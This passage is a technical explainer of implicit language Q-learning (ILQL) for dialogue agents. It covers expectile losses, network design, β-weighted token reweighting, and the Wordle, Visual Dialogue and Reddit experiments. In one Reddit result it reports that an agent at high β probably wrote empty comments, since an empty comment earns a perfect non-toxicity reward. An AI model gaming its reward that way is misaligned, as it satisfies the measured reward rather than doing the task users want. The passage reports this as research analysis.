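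An expectile also depends on how often each choice occurs. If the choice worth 10 makes up only 1% of the logged choices and the rest are worth 0, V is 0.83 at τ = 0.9 and reaches 5 only at τ = 0.99. Like conservatism, IQL works least well when good behaviour is rare in the logs.

### Why V and Q need separate losses

Kostrikov and colleagues reject the most direct way to use an expectile, which would be to apply it to the SARSA targets, because those targets vary with both the agent's next choice and the other side's response. The agent doesn't control that response.

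Suppose an agent can offer an angry customer either a refund or a voucher. The refund always leads to an outcome worth 6. The voucher leads to an outcome worth 10 with half the customers and 0 with the rest, so its true value is 5. The expectile of the outcomes at τ = 0.9 is 9 for the voucher and 6 for the refund. The agent would then offer the voucher because some conversations went well by luck, even though the refund is better on average.

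IQL avoids this by splitting the backup into two losses:

- For V, the expectile loss L(Q(s, a) − V(s))
- For Q, the ordinary squared error (r + γ V(s′) − Q(s, a))²

The squared error averages over the customers' responses, so the voucher gets its true value of 5 and the refund gets 6. The expectile then gives more weight to the better choice, so V is 5.9 if the two are equally common.

Both losses need only a logged state, the logged action, its reward and the next state. Q-learning computes its target using a maximum over next actions. Implicit Q-learning replaces that maximum with V(s′), and V learns only from the Q-values of logged actions, so a far too high Q-value for a reply that isn't in the logs does not enter either loss. The network may still produce such a value, which matters when the agent generates a reply.

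### What repeated improvement adds in mazes

Kostrikov and colleagues first compared IQL with single-step improvement in a small U-shaped maze. The agent earned a reward of 10 for reaching the goal, and a quarter of its moves sent it to a random square. The logs contained one optimal route and 99 random walks. The single-step method's value estimates shrank so quickly with distance from the goal that noise dominated them, and the resulting policy was poor. IQL's estimates with τ = 0.95 closely matched the optimal values.

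The next test used the simulated robot mazes in which CQL had done well. Over six mazes, IQL scored a total of 378.0, CQL 303.6 and a single-step method 125.3. In the four medium and large mazes, which require stitching, the single-step method never scored above 0.3, while IQL scored between 39.6 and 71.2. IQL also took about 20 minutes to train, compared with 80 for CQL.

On nine walking and running tasks, however, the totals were 692.4 for IQL, 698.5 for CQL and 684.6 for the single-step method. Repeated improvement hardly mattered on these tasks, whose logs contained many near-optimal runs, but it mattered a great deal where the logs had few or no good complete examples. The language experiments show the same pattern, though with much smaller differences.

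### Histories that occur only once

Long conversation histories rarely repeat, so IQL faces a difficulty in dialogue that it does not face in a maze. This is an inference from IQL's losses, not an experimental result.

Nearly every history in the logs has exactly one next token. The expectile of a single number is that number for any τ. If the method stored its values in a lookup table, V would therefore equal the value of the logged token, and IQL would reduce to SARSA.

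A neural network avoids this only by generalising across similar histories, which stitching also requires. Its value estimate is then a compromise between the values of different choices made in comparable situations, and τ sets how strongly the estimate favours the higher values. Kostrikov and colleagues say they rely on the network's generalisation to estimate the value of the best available action. In dialogue, almost all the averaging depends on that generalisation.

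The same applies to the averaging that is supposed to remove luck. If the Q-network memorises individual conversations, a voucher that happened to please one customer keeps its value of 10, and V moves towards that value. Lucky outcomes raise V more when the network fits each conversation more closely and when τ is higher.

### The ILQL loss

Snell and colleagues made three changes to IQL to create ILQL. They train on whole sequences of tokens, add a conservatism term, and use the advantages to adjust the token probabilities of a supervised language model as it generates a reply. In IQL, Kostrikov and colleagues instead train a separate policy to imitate logged actions, giving more weight to those with higher advantages.

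For a conversation with histories hᵢ and logged agent tokens aᵢ, the full loss is the sum over i of

(rᵢ + γ V(hᵢ₊₁) − Q(hᵢ, aᵢ))²
+ L(Q̂(hᵢ, aᵢ) − V(hᵢ))
+ α [log Σ exp Q(hᵢ, a) − Q(hᵢ, aᵢ)]

The top line trains Q, the middle line trains V with the expectile loss, and the bottom line is the conservatism term. Q̂ is the estimate from a slowly changing copy of the value network. The sum inside the logarithm runs over every token a in the vocabulary.

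The reply "I have issued your refund" shows how the lines work together, with γ = 0.99, τ = 0.7 and no immediate reward for the token "issued". If V is 0.8 for the history after "issued", the target for that token is about 0.79, so training raises a current Q-value of 0.5. If Q̂ is also 0.5 for the token and V is 0.3 for the history before it, the difference is +0.2, which gets a weight of 0.7 and adds 0.028 to the loss. If that V were 0.7 instead, the difference would be −0.2, with a weight of 0.3 and a loss of 0.012. Training therefore raises V towards good choices more readily than it lowers V towards bad ones. None of these calculations uses the unseen token "cancelled".

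When ILQL generates a reply, it adjusts the probability of every token in the vocabulary, including tokens whose Q-values were never corrected by a training target. The supervised model gives most of these tokens very low probabilities, but Snell and colleagues found that the probabilities were often not low enough, so an unlikely token with a badly wrong Q-value could occasionally be chosen. ILQL therefore adds a conservatism term, the token-level cross-entropy form of the CQL penalty, which pushes such Q-values down.

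The conservatism term protects against unseen tokens, but it can also shrink the differences in value between tokens that the logs contain. Suppose two equally common tokens lead to returns of 0 and 1, and every other token's Q-value is already far below theirs. Without the term, their Q-values would settle 1 apart. With α = 1, the combined loss is lowest when they are about 0.67 apart, because cross-entropy on its own would give equally common tokens equal values.

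Snell and colleagues write that an arbitrary small α below 1 typically works well, but they tuned it by hand for each task, to 1.0 for the picture game, 0.25 for Reddit comments and 0.0001 for Wordle. They report that performance was not very sensitive to the exact value.

*On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation* (2023) changes the conservatism term to compare the values with the supervised model's scores over the vocabulary. The original term treats the one logged token as the right answer and every alternative as equally wrong. The change should penalize sensible words less when the logged agent didn't use them.

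### Three networks

Snell and colleagues use three transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models, each with the architecture of GPT-2 small.

| Network | Output at each position | How it learns |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | A probability for every token | Ordinary fine-tuning on the agent's side of the logs |
| Value network | Two Q-values for every token, and one V for the history | The ILQL loss |
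| Target network | Two slower-changing Q-values for every token | It copies 0.5% of the value network's weights at each update |

The value network ends in three small networks, called *heads*, which share a transformer. Two heads estimate Q and one estimates V. Each has two layers, with a hidden layer twice as wide as the transformer's internal representation of a token.

The two Q heads start from different random weights, so their errors differ. Q̂ is the lower of the two target estimates, which counteracts some of the upward bias from the expectile. V and Q are each trained on the other's estimates, so an error in either could quickly feed back into the other if both used the newest estimates. The target network therefore changes slowly. At 0.5% per update, it needs about 140 updates to close half the distance to a fixed set of weights.

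A transformer also makes the backups efficient. Because each position has access only to earlier tokens, a single pass over a conversation produces the values for all its histories. By contrast, generating CHAI's candidate replies for the picture game took more than 30 hours on one graphics processor before training could start.

ILQL's extra networks require more computation. Snell and colleagues put its training time at about twice that of supervised learning, and two of the three transformers must run whenever the agent replies.

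*Q-SFT* (2024) raises a more basic objection to this architecture. A pretrained language model's output layer already encodes what the model learned about text, but a value head starts from scratch, so training may discard some of that knowledge. The paper also cites work that attributes the poor scaling of value learning to regression towards moving targets. ILQL's Q and V losses both use such targets, and the slow target network only reduces their movement.

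Researchers still use implicit Q-learning. *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats ILQL as one of two popular ways to fine-tune a language model on a fixed set of multi-turn data. *Best-of-Q* (2026) applies IQL to agents built on models that process both images and text, partly because IQL can learn from successful and failed attempts without training a policy at the same time.

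### The training loop

With the settings for the picture game, training proceeds as follows.

1. Fine-tune a pretrained language model to predict the agent's tokens in the logs. Stop when its loss on held-out conversations rises above its training loss. This is the supervised model.
2. Build the value network from pretrained weights and add the two Q heads and the V head. Copy it to make the target network.
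3. Draw 64 conversations from the logs and cut any that exceed 1,024 tokens. Put each turn's reward on its end-of-turn token and zero on the agent's other tokens.
4. Run the value network and the target network over each conversation. At every agent token, read off the Q-values and V.
5. For each agent token, add γ times the V of the next history to the immediate reward. After an end-of-turn token, the next history includes the other speaker's answer. After the last token of a conversation, nothing follows and V counts as zero.
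6. Compute the squared error between this target and each Q head's value for the logged token.
7. Take the lower of the two target Q-values for the logged token and compute the expectile loss for V.
8. Compute the cross-entropy loss on the Q-values and multiply it by α.
9. Add the losses and update the value network's weights.
10. Move the target network's weights 0.5% of the way towards the value network's.
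11. Return to step 3 until the values stop improving.

Steps 3 to 11 don't use the supervised model, so a developer can train it before, after or alongside the value network. In the official code repository, *Implicit Language Q Learning*, Sea-Snell recommends training the supervised model first but also provides a setting for joint training. The open-source library trlX includes the supervised loss in its total loss, with an adjustable weight. Snell and colleagues trained each model on a single graphics processor in at most three days.

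### Wordle with invented players

Snell and colleagues chose the word game Wordle because it let them measure results objectively and control the quality of the logs. The agent has six attempts to guess a five-letter word. After each guess, it learns which letters are in the right place, which belong elsewhere in the word and which do not occur. Each wrong guess earns −1 and the correct one earns 0, so scores run from −6 to 0. For this game they trained the GPT-2 small architecture from random weights, with a tiny vocabulary of letters and colours, so the results do not depend on prior knowledge of English.

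Their first test was designed to make single-step improvement fail. They generated games from three artificial players:

- The expert always plays the word expected to reveal the most information. It supplied 9% of the games.
- The repeater opens with the same two guesses as the expert, but then just repeats one of them until it loses. It supplied 45.5%.
- The moderate player picks a random word half the time and otherwise picks a word that fits the clues. It supplied the remaining 45.5%.

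About five out of six games with an expert opening therefore came from the repeater. A method that estimates the value of logged behaviour will rate expert openings below the moderate player's, because games that start with them usually end badly in the logs. Estimating value under good play from the third guess onwards should reverse that ranking.

As expected, ILQL more often gave higher Q-values to the expert openings, while the single-step method did the reverse. This confirms that the expectile backup can work as it should in theory, but the test suits the method unusually well. The expert and the repeater produce identical histories up to the third guess, so the network does not have to recognise that two differently worded situations are alike. The result also covers only the ranking of Q-values, not the number of games won.

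### Wordle with human games

A more natural test used 214,930 games that people had posted on Twitter. The posts showed the coloured squares but not the words, so the researchers filled in words that would have produced the same colours. This preserves the number of turns people needed, but the guesses may differ from the ones they made. To make the task manageable, the researchers used a list built from 200 randomly chosen words.

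| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Expert player, as an approximate upper bound | −1.75 ± 0.02 |
| ILQL | −2.13 ± 0.03 |
| Single-step reinforcement learning | −2.23 ± 0.03 |
| Filtered fine-tuning | −2.38 ± 0.03 |
| Fine-tuning | −2.61 ± 0.03 |

The single-step method here is ILQL with τ set to 0.5. It has the same networks, conservatism term and way of choosing tokens, so the comparison nearly isolates the effect of the expectile. The single-step method closed 44% of the gap between fine-tuning and the expert, and ILQL closed 56%. Most of the benefit came from learning values at all, and repeated improvement added about a tenth of a guess per game.

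Even that advantage depended on the settings. Snell and colleagues reported the best result for each method, choosing from twelve combinations of settings for ILQL and four for the single-step method. Three of the ILQL combinations used the Q-values without the supervised model, and they lost every game. Four of the other nine beat the best single-step result, one equalled it and four did worse. The four that did worse included all three combinations with τ = 0.9, so leaning most strongly towards the maximum did not help on this task.

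### Visual Dialogue

The picture game comes from Visual Dialogue, a dataset by Das and colleagues in which one person asks questions about an image that only the other can see. Snell and colleagues trained their agents to ask the questions. The agent starts with a caption, and a model by Das and colleagues answers its questions during testing. Another model tries to predict the image from the dialogue and ranks candidate images by how well they fit.

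The conversation succeeds when the true image has overtaken half of the candidates that ranked above it at the start. If 200 images fit the caption better than the true one, for example, the agent must bring that number below about 100. Snell and colleagues scored the agents with three rewards:

- The **standard reward** takes off one point for each turn before the successful one, which ends the conversation.
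- The **yes/no reward** adds the two-point penalty described earlier, for answers that are exactly "yes" or "no".
- The **conservative yes/no reward** subtracts 2 whenever the answer contains any of a list of strings, including "yes", "no", "can't", "maybe", "looks" and "appears".

The conservative version catches answers such as "it appears so", which the exact-match version misses. It also catches harmless answers. Taken literally, it penalises "snow" because the word contains "no".

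Both penalties depend on what the other speaker says, so the agent can't escape them just by avoiding certain words. It has to learn which questions tend to produce penalized answers. The logs offer little guidance by example, because people in the original dataset asked many yes/no questions.

| Method | Standard reward | Yes/no reward | Conservative yes/no reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILQL | −5.21 ± 0.13 | −5.57 ± 0.13 | −6.57 ± 0.18 |
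| Single-step reinforcement learning | −5.14 ± 0.13 | −5.91 ± 0.14 | −7.63 ± 0.20 |
| Filtered fine-tuning | −5.07 ± 0.13 | −7.48 ± 0.21 | −9.13 ± 0.22 |
| Fine-tuning | −5.25 ± 0.13 | −10.85 ± 0.27 | −15.16 ± 0.35 |

ILQL scored about the same as the other three methods on the standard reward, and filtered fine-tuning was nominally the best. The logged questions were already close to optimal for identifying images, so there was little to improve, much as with the running robots.

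The results differ when the reward favours something the logged speakers were not trying to do. Under the yes/no reward, ILQL scored −5.57 and plain fine-tuning −10.85. Fine-tuning only on conversations with few yes/no answers closed a good part of the gap, but the model still copied whatever yes/no questions those conversations contained.

The scores can also be used to estimate how the agents behaved. Fine-tuning ignores rewards, so the fine-tuned agent is the same in every column, and its scores differ only because of the penalty. It lost an extra 5.6 points under the yes/no reward, which subtracts 2 points for each "yes" or "no" answer, so its conversations contained about 2.8 such answers on average. Snell and colleagues also tested each ILQL agent on the two rewards it had not trained on, which allows the same calculation.

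| Agent | Score on the standard reward | "Yes" or "no" answers per conversation | Answers penalised by the conservative reward, per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | −5.25 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| ILQL trained on the standard reward | −5.21 | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| ILQL trained on the yes/no reward | −5.41 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| ILQL trained on the conservative reward | −5.29 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

ILQL nearly eliminated the penalised answers, and any loss in performance on its main task was too small to distinguish from chance. The agent trained on the exact match still received more than one vague or wordier answer per conversation, because its reward did not penalise them. Under the narrower rule, the agent trained on the broader rule scored −5.42, at least as well as the −5.57 of the agent trained on the narrower rule itself. The broader penalty worked better here, even though it also caught answers it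 should not have.

The sample conversations are less impressive. In one, the agent trained on the conservative reward asks for the colour of some people's shirts and trousers, gets an answer to each, and then asks both questions again. Colour questions rarely produce a yes or no, and the reward doesn't penalise repetition beyond the usual penalty for another turn.

Single-step learning accounts for most of the improvement in this task too. With the yes/no reward, it achieved about 94% of ILQL's gain over fine-tuning, and with the conservative reward it achieved 88%. Repeated improvement added another 0.34 and 1.06 points, respectively. The 1.06-point gain is well outside the margins of error, and it occurred under the conservative reward, where the logs were furthest from the rewarded behavior.

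### Other algorithms on the same task

Snell and colleagues used the yes/no reward to compare ILQL with other ways of learning from the logs. They ran every algorithm on GPT-2 small, so their 2022 results are a controlled comparison at that scale, but they aren't direct evidence of how the methods would rank on today's far larger models.

The right-hand column gives the standard deviation of each algorithm's score across the settings the researchers tried. A lower figure suggests that the algorithm needs less tuning.

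| Algorithm | Best score | Variation between settings |
|---|---|---|
| ILQL | −5.57 ± 0.13 | 0.46 |
| Single-step reinforcement learning | −5.91 ± 0.14 | 0.35 |
| Decision transformer | −6.70 ± 0.17 | 1.15 |
| Per-token CQL | −7.32 ± 0.17 | 1.98 |
| Filtered fine-tuning | −7.48 ± 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Ψ-learning | −10.05 ± 0.18 | 0.60 |
| Fine-tuning | −10.85 ± 0.27 | – |

The comparison with CQL is the most useful for judging the expectile. Snell and colleagues' per-token CQL uses the same networks as ILQL and the same kind of conservatism term. It differs mainly in its backup, which takes the maximum Q-value over the whole vocabulary instead of using V. CQL did best with α = 1, the value ILQL also used, but its result was still 1.75 points worse than ILQL's. Conservatism alone evidently did not make it safe to take the maximum, and leaving unseen tokens out of the backup clearly improved the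 result.

A *decision transformer* doesn't estimate values. It learns to predict the agent's tokens from the history and the return that followed, and the user then sets a high target return. With a target of 0, a perfect return, it scored −6.70, better than filtered fine-tuning. With a target of −1 it scored −8.15, and with targets of −5 or lower it did barely better than plain fine-tuning. Much of its variation therefore comes from mediocre targets, which nobody would choose in practice.

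The researchers tried values of α from 0.1 to 10 for CQL, but they fixed ILQL's α at a value they had already tuned by hand and varied only τ and the strength of the advantages. With α held at 1, CQL's scores ranged only from −7.32 to −7.84, whereas ILQL's ranged from −5.57 to −7.01. ILQL's worst setting still beat CQL's best, which is solid evidence that it performs better. The evidence that ILQL is easier to tune is much weaker, because the researchers did not test the two algorithms over the same range of settings.

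## How values become replies, and how the text becomes incoherent

To write a reply, an agent trained with ILQL needs a rule that combines the supervised model's token probabilities with the value network's estimates. Researchers call this step *policy extraction*. Snell and colleagues do it without further training, by raising or lowering the supervised probabilities according to the learned advantages:

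π(a|h) ∝ p(a|h) × exp(β [Q(h, a) − V(h)])

Here h is the conversation so far, and p and π are the probabilities that the supervised model and the agent, respectively, assign to token a. The sign ∝ means the agent rescales the results to add up to 1.

### Deriving the rule

The rule solves a trade-off between a high advantage and staying close to the supervised model. Write A for the advantage. At a single position, the agent chooses π to maximise

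Σ π(a) A(a) − (1/β) Σ π(a) log [π(a)/p(a)]

The second sum is the KL divergence from the supervised model, and 1/β is its price. The probabilities must add up to 1, so at the maximum the derivative is the same for every token. This gives

A(a) − (1/β) log [π(a)/p(a)] = constant

Solving for π(a) gives the rule above. KL-control makes the same trade-off during training. ILQL makes it when the agent generates a reply, so a developer can change β without retraining.

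V(h) is the same for every token at a given position, so it cancels out when the agent rescales the probabilities. Using Q alone would give the same replies.

The derivation covers one token at a time. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows that token-by-token reweighting can also solve the trade-off exactly for a whole reply, but only if each value is the average exponentiated reward over the ways the original model might finish the text. ILQL learns its values with an expectile instead, so its rule is an approximation for whole replies.

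Later researchers have kept the rule. *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations* (2024) applies it to dialogue agents trained with ILQL. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of it to steer Qwen3 and Llama 3 models.

### What β does

With β = 0, the exponential is 1 for every token, so the agent's token probabilities are the same as the supervised model's. As β grows, differences in advantage have more effect on which token the agent picks. With β = ∞, the agent always picks the token with the highest Q-value, regardless of the supervised probabilities.

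The effect of a given β depends on the size of the rewards. Doubling every reward roughly doubles the advantages, which has the same effect as doubling β. A good setting for one task is therefore a poor guide to the setting for another. Snell and colleagues tried values of 4, 8, 16 and ∞ on the two games and 1 to 32 on Reddit comments, while Hu and colleagues use 1 by default.

### One overrated token

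Suppose the shop's agent has written "I have", and the supervised model has three candidates for the next word. "Received" would begin a harmless acknowledgement, and "issued" would begin the refund message, which is slightly better. "Forgotten" is a poor choice, but it never appears here in the logs, and the value network wrongly gives it an advantage of 1.0.

| Next token | Supervised probability | Estimated advantage | β = 1 | β = 4 | β = 8 |
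|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| received | 70% | 0 | 64.7% | 37.0% | 2.2% |
| issued | 29% | 0.2 | 32.8% | 34.1% | 4.5% |
| forgotten | 1% | 1.0 (mistaken) | 2.5% | 28.9% | 93.3% |

The mistake barely matters at β = 1, but at β = 8 it determines the reply, because an advantage of about 0.53 is then enough to cancel a probability ratio of 70 to 1. If the network had correctly given "forgotten" a low value, such as −1, the same β would have produced "issued" 67% of the time, so a high β makes the agent follow good estimates as well as bad ones.

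On every task except the Reddit one, Snell and colleagues always took the most likely token after the adjustment rather than sampling from these probabilities. In this example, the agent would then write "received" for any β below about 4.25 and "forgotten" for any β above it. It would never write "issued", the best of the three.

An extrapolation error in a single value estimate can lead to a whole paragraph of nonsense, because the first wrong token makes further errors more likely. After "I have forgotten", the supervised model has to continue a message unlike anything in its training data, and the value network has to evaluate the continuations. Both are less reliable on such text. If the agent sends the message, the customer's puzzled reply takes the conversation even further from the logs.

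Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, found a similar weakness in simulated robots. The robots often chose well in situations covered by the data, and their performance depended mainly on how they handled unfamiliar situations during testing. A dialogue agent could have the same problem because its own words become part of the next situation.

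### Small errors add up over a long reply

Even a small error can do damage. If the agent had a 2.5% chance of picking a bad token at each position in a thirty-token reply, 53% of its replies would contain at least one bad token.

Rohatgi and colleagues analyse a subtler case. A model writes strings of the letters a, b and c, all equally likely, and any string containing a c is worthless. The letters a and b are equally good, but the value estimate is 10% too high whenever the latest letter is an a. With token-by-token reweighting, the model then writes an a 52% of the time instead of 50%. This bias is hard to notice in one letter, but it has the same direction at every position. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the distance between the resulting distribution of strings and the correct one grows at least in proportion to the error in the value estimate times the square root of the string's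 length, up to a ceiling.

A high β also magnifies small errors in the Q-values. If a Q-value is 0.1 too high, the token's weight is too large by a factor of 1.1 at β = 1, 2.2 at β = 8 and about 25 at β = 32.

Rohatgi and colleagues' remedy lets the model delete its last token, with a probability that depends on the estimated value of the text so far. This helps when the value network detects a mistake one token too late. In theory, the method avoids the build-up of errors. In several small experiments, it matched the intended distribution better than plain reweighting, though it usually needed more computation. A dialogue agent could use this method only within an unfinished message, because it can't take back text the customer has already read.

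Another remedy is to train the value network on the unfamiliar text. *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (2025) repeatedly generates replies with the guided model and uses them to improve the value estimates. However, each new reply needs a reward, and a developer with only logs cannot supply one if the reward depends on how a customer reacts.

### Safeguards

The conservatism term is one safeguard against mistakes like "forgotten". Snell and colleagues describe others that apply while the agent is generating text. The table applies each of those, and a lower β, to the "I have" example, starting from β = 8.

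| Safeguard | Probability of "forgotten" | Probability of "issued" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 4.5% |
| Top-p filtering with p = 0.95 | 0% | 67.2% |
| Temperature of 0.5 for the supervised model | 24.7% | 34.6% |
| Conservatism that lowers the mistaken advantage to 0.2 | 2.3% | 65.7% |
| β reduced to 1 | 2.5% | 32.8% |

*Top-p filtering* keeps the most likely tokens until their supervised probabilities add up to at least p, and discards the rest. Here "received" and "issued" already reach 99%, so the filter discards "forgotten". This works well when rare tokens are bad, but if the logged agents hardly ever offered refunds, the filter could remove the token that begins the best reply.

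A *temperature* below 1 makes the supervised model's likely tokens more likely and its unlikely tokens less likely. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities before rescaling. With β = 8, this ranks the tokens in the same order as β = 4 does at a temperature of 1, so an agent that always takes the top token would write the same reply under both settings.

Snell and colleagues found that both adjusting the supervised probabilities in these ways and training with the conservatism term often work. They preferred the conservatism term because it left less to tune when the agent generates text. *Q-SFT* builds the caution into the values by training the language model's token probabilities to serve as Q-values, using a weighted form of the usual training loss. In theory, ignoring errors from limited data, these values do not exceed the true Q-values.

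A moderate β is the simplest safeguard, but it also weakens correct advantages. Hu and colleagues avoid part of this compromise by steering only the tokens where the base model's uncertainty, measured by entropy, exceeds a threshold. A threshold of around 1.0 worked best across models. The entropy in the "I have" example is below that, so the system would not intervene. It would avoid "forgotten" but also lose the small gain from "issued".

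Hu and colleagues usually got their best results when they steered between 20% and 80% of tokens. When they steered every token, raising β sometimes made helpfulness scores much worse. They tested single replies to prompts and scored them mainly with a reward model, so the result may not carry over to longer conversations.

The results of the same experiments depended heavily on the values. When every token was steered, values from a network trained to judge unfinished text raised the smaller Qwen3 model's helpfulness score from 1.81 to 5.53. An earlier method, which uses a reward model meant for complete replies to score unfinished ones, lowered the helpfulness score to −9.57.

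### What happened to the text as β rose

Snell and colleagues measured the effect of β on an agent that writes one reply to a Reddit post or comment. The reward penalised comments that an automatic filter marked as toxic. They used the following measures:

- **ROUGE-L** compares the order of words in the agent's comment with the comment a person wrote in the same place. Higher scores mean more overlap.
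- **BERTScore** compares the two comments using a language model's internal representations, so it can recognise similar meanings in different words.
- **Entropy** measures how unpredictable the agent's comment is. An entropy of 2 nats, the unit used here, is equivalent to choosing between about seven equally likely comments.

| β | ILQL: ROUGE-L | ILQL: BERTScore | ILQL: entropy | Single-step: ROUGE-L | Single-step: BERTScore | Single-step: entropy |
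|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0.81 | 290 | 7 | 0.81 | 240 |
| 2 | 7 | 0.81 | 222 | 8 | 0.82 | 199 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.81 | 151 | 7 | 0.82 | 111 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.82 | 79 | 3 | 0.81 | 38 |
| 16 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 15 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 4 |
| 32 | 0.35 | 0.77 | 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.03 |

ILQL's overlap with human comments was stable up to β = 8 and then collapsed. The agent was already getting nearly all the available reward at β = 8, so higher settings greatly reduced variety while adding very little reward.

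The single-step agent collapsed sooner and further. Its zeros at β = 32 probably mean that it wrote nothing. Even a poor English comment usually gets a BERTScore well above zero, and an entropy of 0.03 means the agent did almost the same thing every time. An empty comment can't be toxic, so it would earn a perfect reward.

A high β can also reduce the reward. In another test, the researchers trained agents on the votes that comments had received and used a separate model to predict whether new comments would be popular. The single-step agent's score fell from 6.23 out of 10 at β = 1 to 0.09 at β = 8, but ILQL's score rose with β and reached 9.83 at β = 32.

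People noticed the loss of variety. Snell and colleagues showed 41 raters sets of five comments written by the toxicity-trained agent at β = 4 and β = 32. The raters judged the β = 4 set more diverse in 282 of 289 comparisons. The researchers did not ask them which set was better written.

### Four different problems

"Degenerate text" can mean several things, and the measures above do not detect them equally well.

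| Problem | Example from the shop | What would detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Incoherence | "I have forgotten your refund the kettle" | Nothing reliably. ROUGE-L and BERTScore may fall, but they also fall for other reasons |
| Repetition | The agent asks for the order number again after the customer has given it | None of these measures |
| Blandness | The agent answers every message with "Thank you" | Low entropy and the raters' judgements of diversity |
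| Low overlap | "Your money is on its way" where the human agent wrote "I have issued your refund" | ROUGE-L |

Low overlap is not necessarily a fault, because a Reddit post can have thousands of sensible replies. The plain fine-tuned model scored only 7 out of 100 on ROUGE-L. A fall from 7 to 0.35 still shows that the agent stopped writing the way people do, but not whether its comments became nonsensical or merely short and dull.

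The results suggest that agents trained on predicted popularity produced dull text. At β = 4, ILQL had a ROUGE-L score of 0.31 and an entropy of 1.4, but a BERTScore of 0.81, almost the same as the fine-tuned model's 0.82. A stock phrase would produce this pattern, and Snell and colleagues mention that many of the comments were short phrases such as "Yes" or "Thank you".

High entropy is not proof of quality either, because random words would also have high entropy. At β = 1, the toxicity-trained ILQL agent had an entropy of 290, while the fine-tuned model, which is equivalent to β = 0, had 138. The agent may have written longer comments, which raises the total, or its value estimates may have spread probability over more tokens.

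In the picture game, the automatic measures show little damage to the text. ILQL's ROUGE-L scores were 24 or 25, compared with 27 for plain fine-tuning, and its BERTScores were within 0.02 of fine-tuning's. Yet in one sample conversation the agent asks whether a man is wearing an apron, is told "I can't tell", and immediately asks again. Each question is fluent and may resemble one a person asked, so a comparison with human text can miss the repetition.

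The evidence for blandness at high β is therefore strong, but the evidence for incoherence is mostly indirect. Snell and colleagues report that Ψ-learning often produced incomprehensible text, but they did not ask people to rate ILQL's coherence.

### When ignoring the supervised model works

Despite these risks, choosing tokens by Q-value alone was one of the best options in the picture game. With the yes/no reward and τ = 0.7, ILQL's score improved steadily from −6.65 at β = 4 to −5.69 at β = 16 and −5.57 at β = ∞, where tokens are chosen by the value network alone, without the supervised model. The last score is ILQL's best reported result on this reward.

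The same approach lost every game of Wordle. The most likely explanation is that the conservatism term had one ten-thousandth of the weight it had in the picture game. This term is the ordinary language-modelling loss applied to Q-values, so a large weight teaches the value network which tokens are plausible. With such a small weight, the term does little to keep down the values of implausible letters, and the game accepted guesses that weren't words.

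Snell and colleagues tuned ILQL's weight by hand for each task but did not publish its scores at different weights. However, their results for per-token CQL in the picture game support the explanation. With a conservatism weight of 1, raising β from 4 to 16 improved the score from −7.84 to −7.45. With a weight of 0.1, the same change worsened it from −10.08 to −12.92, well below the −10.85 of plain fine-tuning. A high β appears to be safe only if training has already pushed down the values of unseen tokens.

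### Other ways to use the values

A developer can also train a new model on the values or use them to rank complete replies. Snell and colleagues compared these options in the picture game with the yes/no reward. They timed only the token-level and whole-reply methods, on the same type of graphics processor. The variation column again gives the standard deviation across settings.

| Method | Best score | Variation between settings | Seconds per dialogue |
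|---|---|---|---|
| ILQL, choosing tokens | −5.57 ± 0.13 | 0.46 | 5.1 |
| ILQL values with AWR | −5.96 ± 0.13 | 2.82 | – |
| ILQL values with GOLD | −7.58 ± 0.21 | 0.61 | – |
| ILQL, ranking whole replies | −5.89 ± 0.14 | 0.51 | 22.1 |
| CHAI, ranking whole replies | −5.57 ± 0.13 | 1.11 | 12.1 |
| Single-step, ranking whole replies | −7.35 ± 0.17 | 0.21 | 20.4 |

The original IQL trains a separate policy with **advantage-weighted regression (AWR)**, which multiplies the imitation loss for each logged token by exp(β × advantage). With unlimited data and a perfect model, AWR would give the same probabilities as ILQL's rule.

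AWR weights only logged tokens, so the mistaken value of "forgotten" never enters its loss. But the weights can vary so much that a few examples dominate an update. At β = 8, a token with an advantage of 1 gets 2,981 times the weight of one with an advantage of 0. Snell and colleagues suggest that this variation is why training was unstable. AWR scored −5.96 at β = 4, but −11.75 at β = 8 and −12.11 at β = 16, both worse than plain fine-tuning.

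At β = 4, AWR beat ILQL's own rule, which scored −6.65 with the same values. ILQL's advantage came from higher settings of β, where it still worked but AWR did not. AWR also produces a single model that can reply without the value network. Its main practical drawback is that developers have to train a new model for each β they try.

**GOLD** also trains on logged tokens. It gives more weight to tokens that the model being trained already considers likely, with a lower limit on the weight to keep training stable (Baheti, Lu and colleagues, 2023, *Leftover Lunch*). Snell and colleagues adapted GOLD to use ILQL's advantages. With a limit of 0.1, the likelihood part of the formula gives "received" a weight of 0.70, "issued" 0.29, and any token with a probability below 10% a weight of 0.1. This discourages imitation of odd examples but also favours what the model would have said anyway, which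 may explain why GOLD did worst in the comparison.

Training on weighted examples does not always make replies bland. Baheti and colleagues treat each whole reply as one action and discard replies with negative advantages. On a standard test of helpful and harmless replies, their method produced more diverse text than the other methods they compared. But their agents learned from rewards for single replies and did not have to plan across a conversation.

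Park and colleagues found that the choice of extraction method often mattered more than how the values were learned. In a simulated running task, the same IQL training led to a score of 71 with AWR and 101 with a method that adjusts actions directly towards higher Q-values while keeping them close to the data. That method was at least as good as AWR in 15 of 16 settings. It has no simple equivalent for text because it makes small changes to an action, such as the force on a joint, and a token such as "issued" can't be changed by a small amount.

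**Ranking whole replies**, as CHAI does, limits incoherence because the values cannot cause an unlikely token to be chosen mid-sentence. It is also slower, though part of the speed difference in the table may come from differences in the code, since the researchers optimised each method separately.

More candidates generally improve the score. The whole-reply version of ILQL scored −7.08 with four candidates, −6.04 with eight and −5.89 with sixteen. CHAI improved from −7.03 to −5.57 over the same range. But a larger set is more likely to contain a reply whose value is badly overestimated. If 1% of the supervised model's replies are badly overestimated, at least one appears among four candidates 4% of the time and among sixteen 15% of the time, and the agent will usually choose it.

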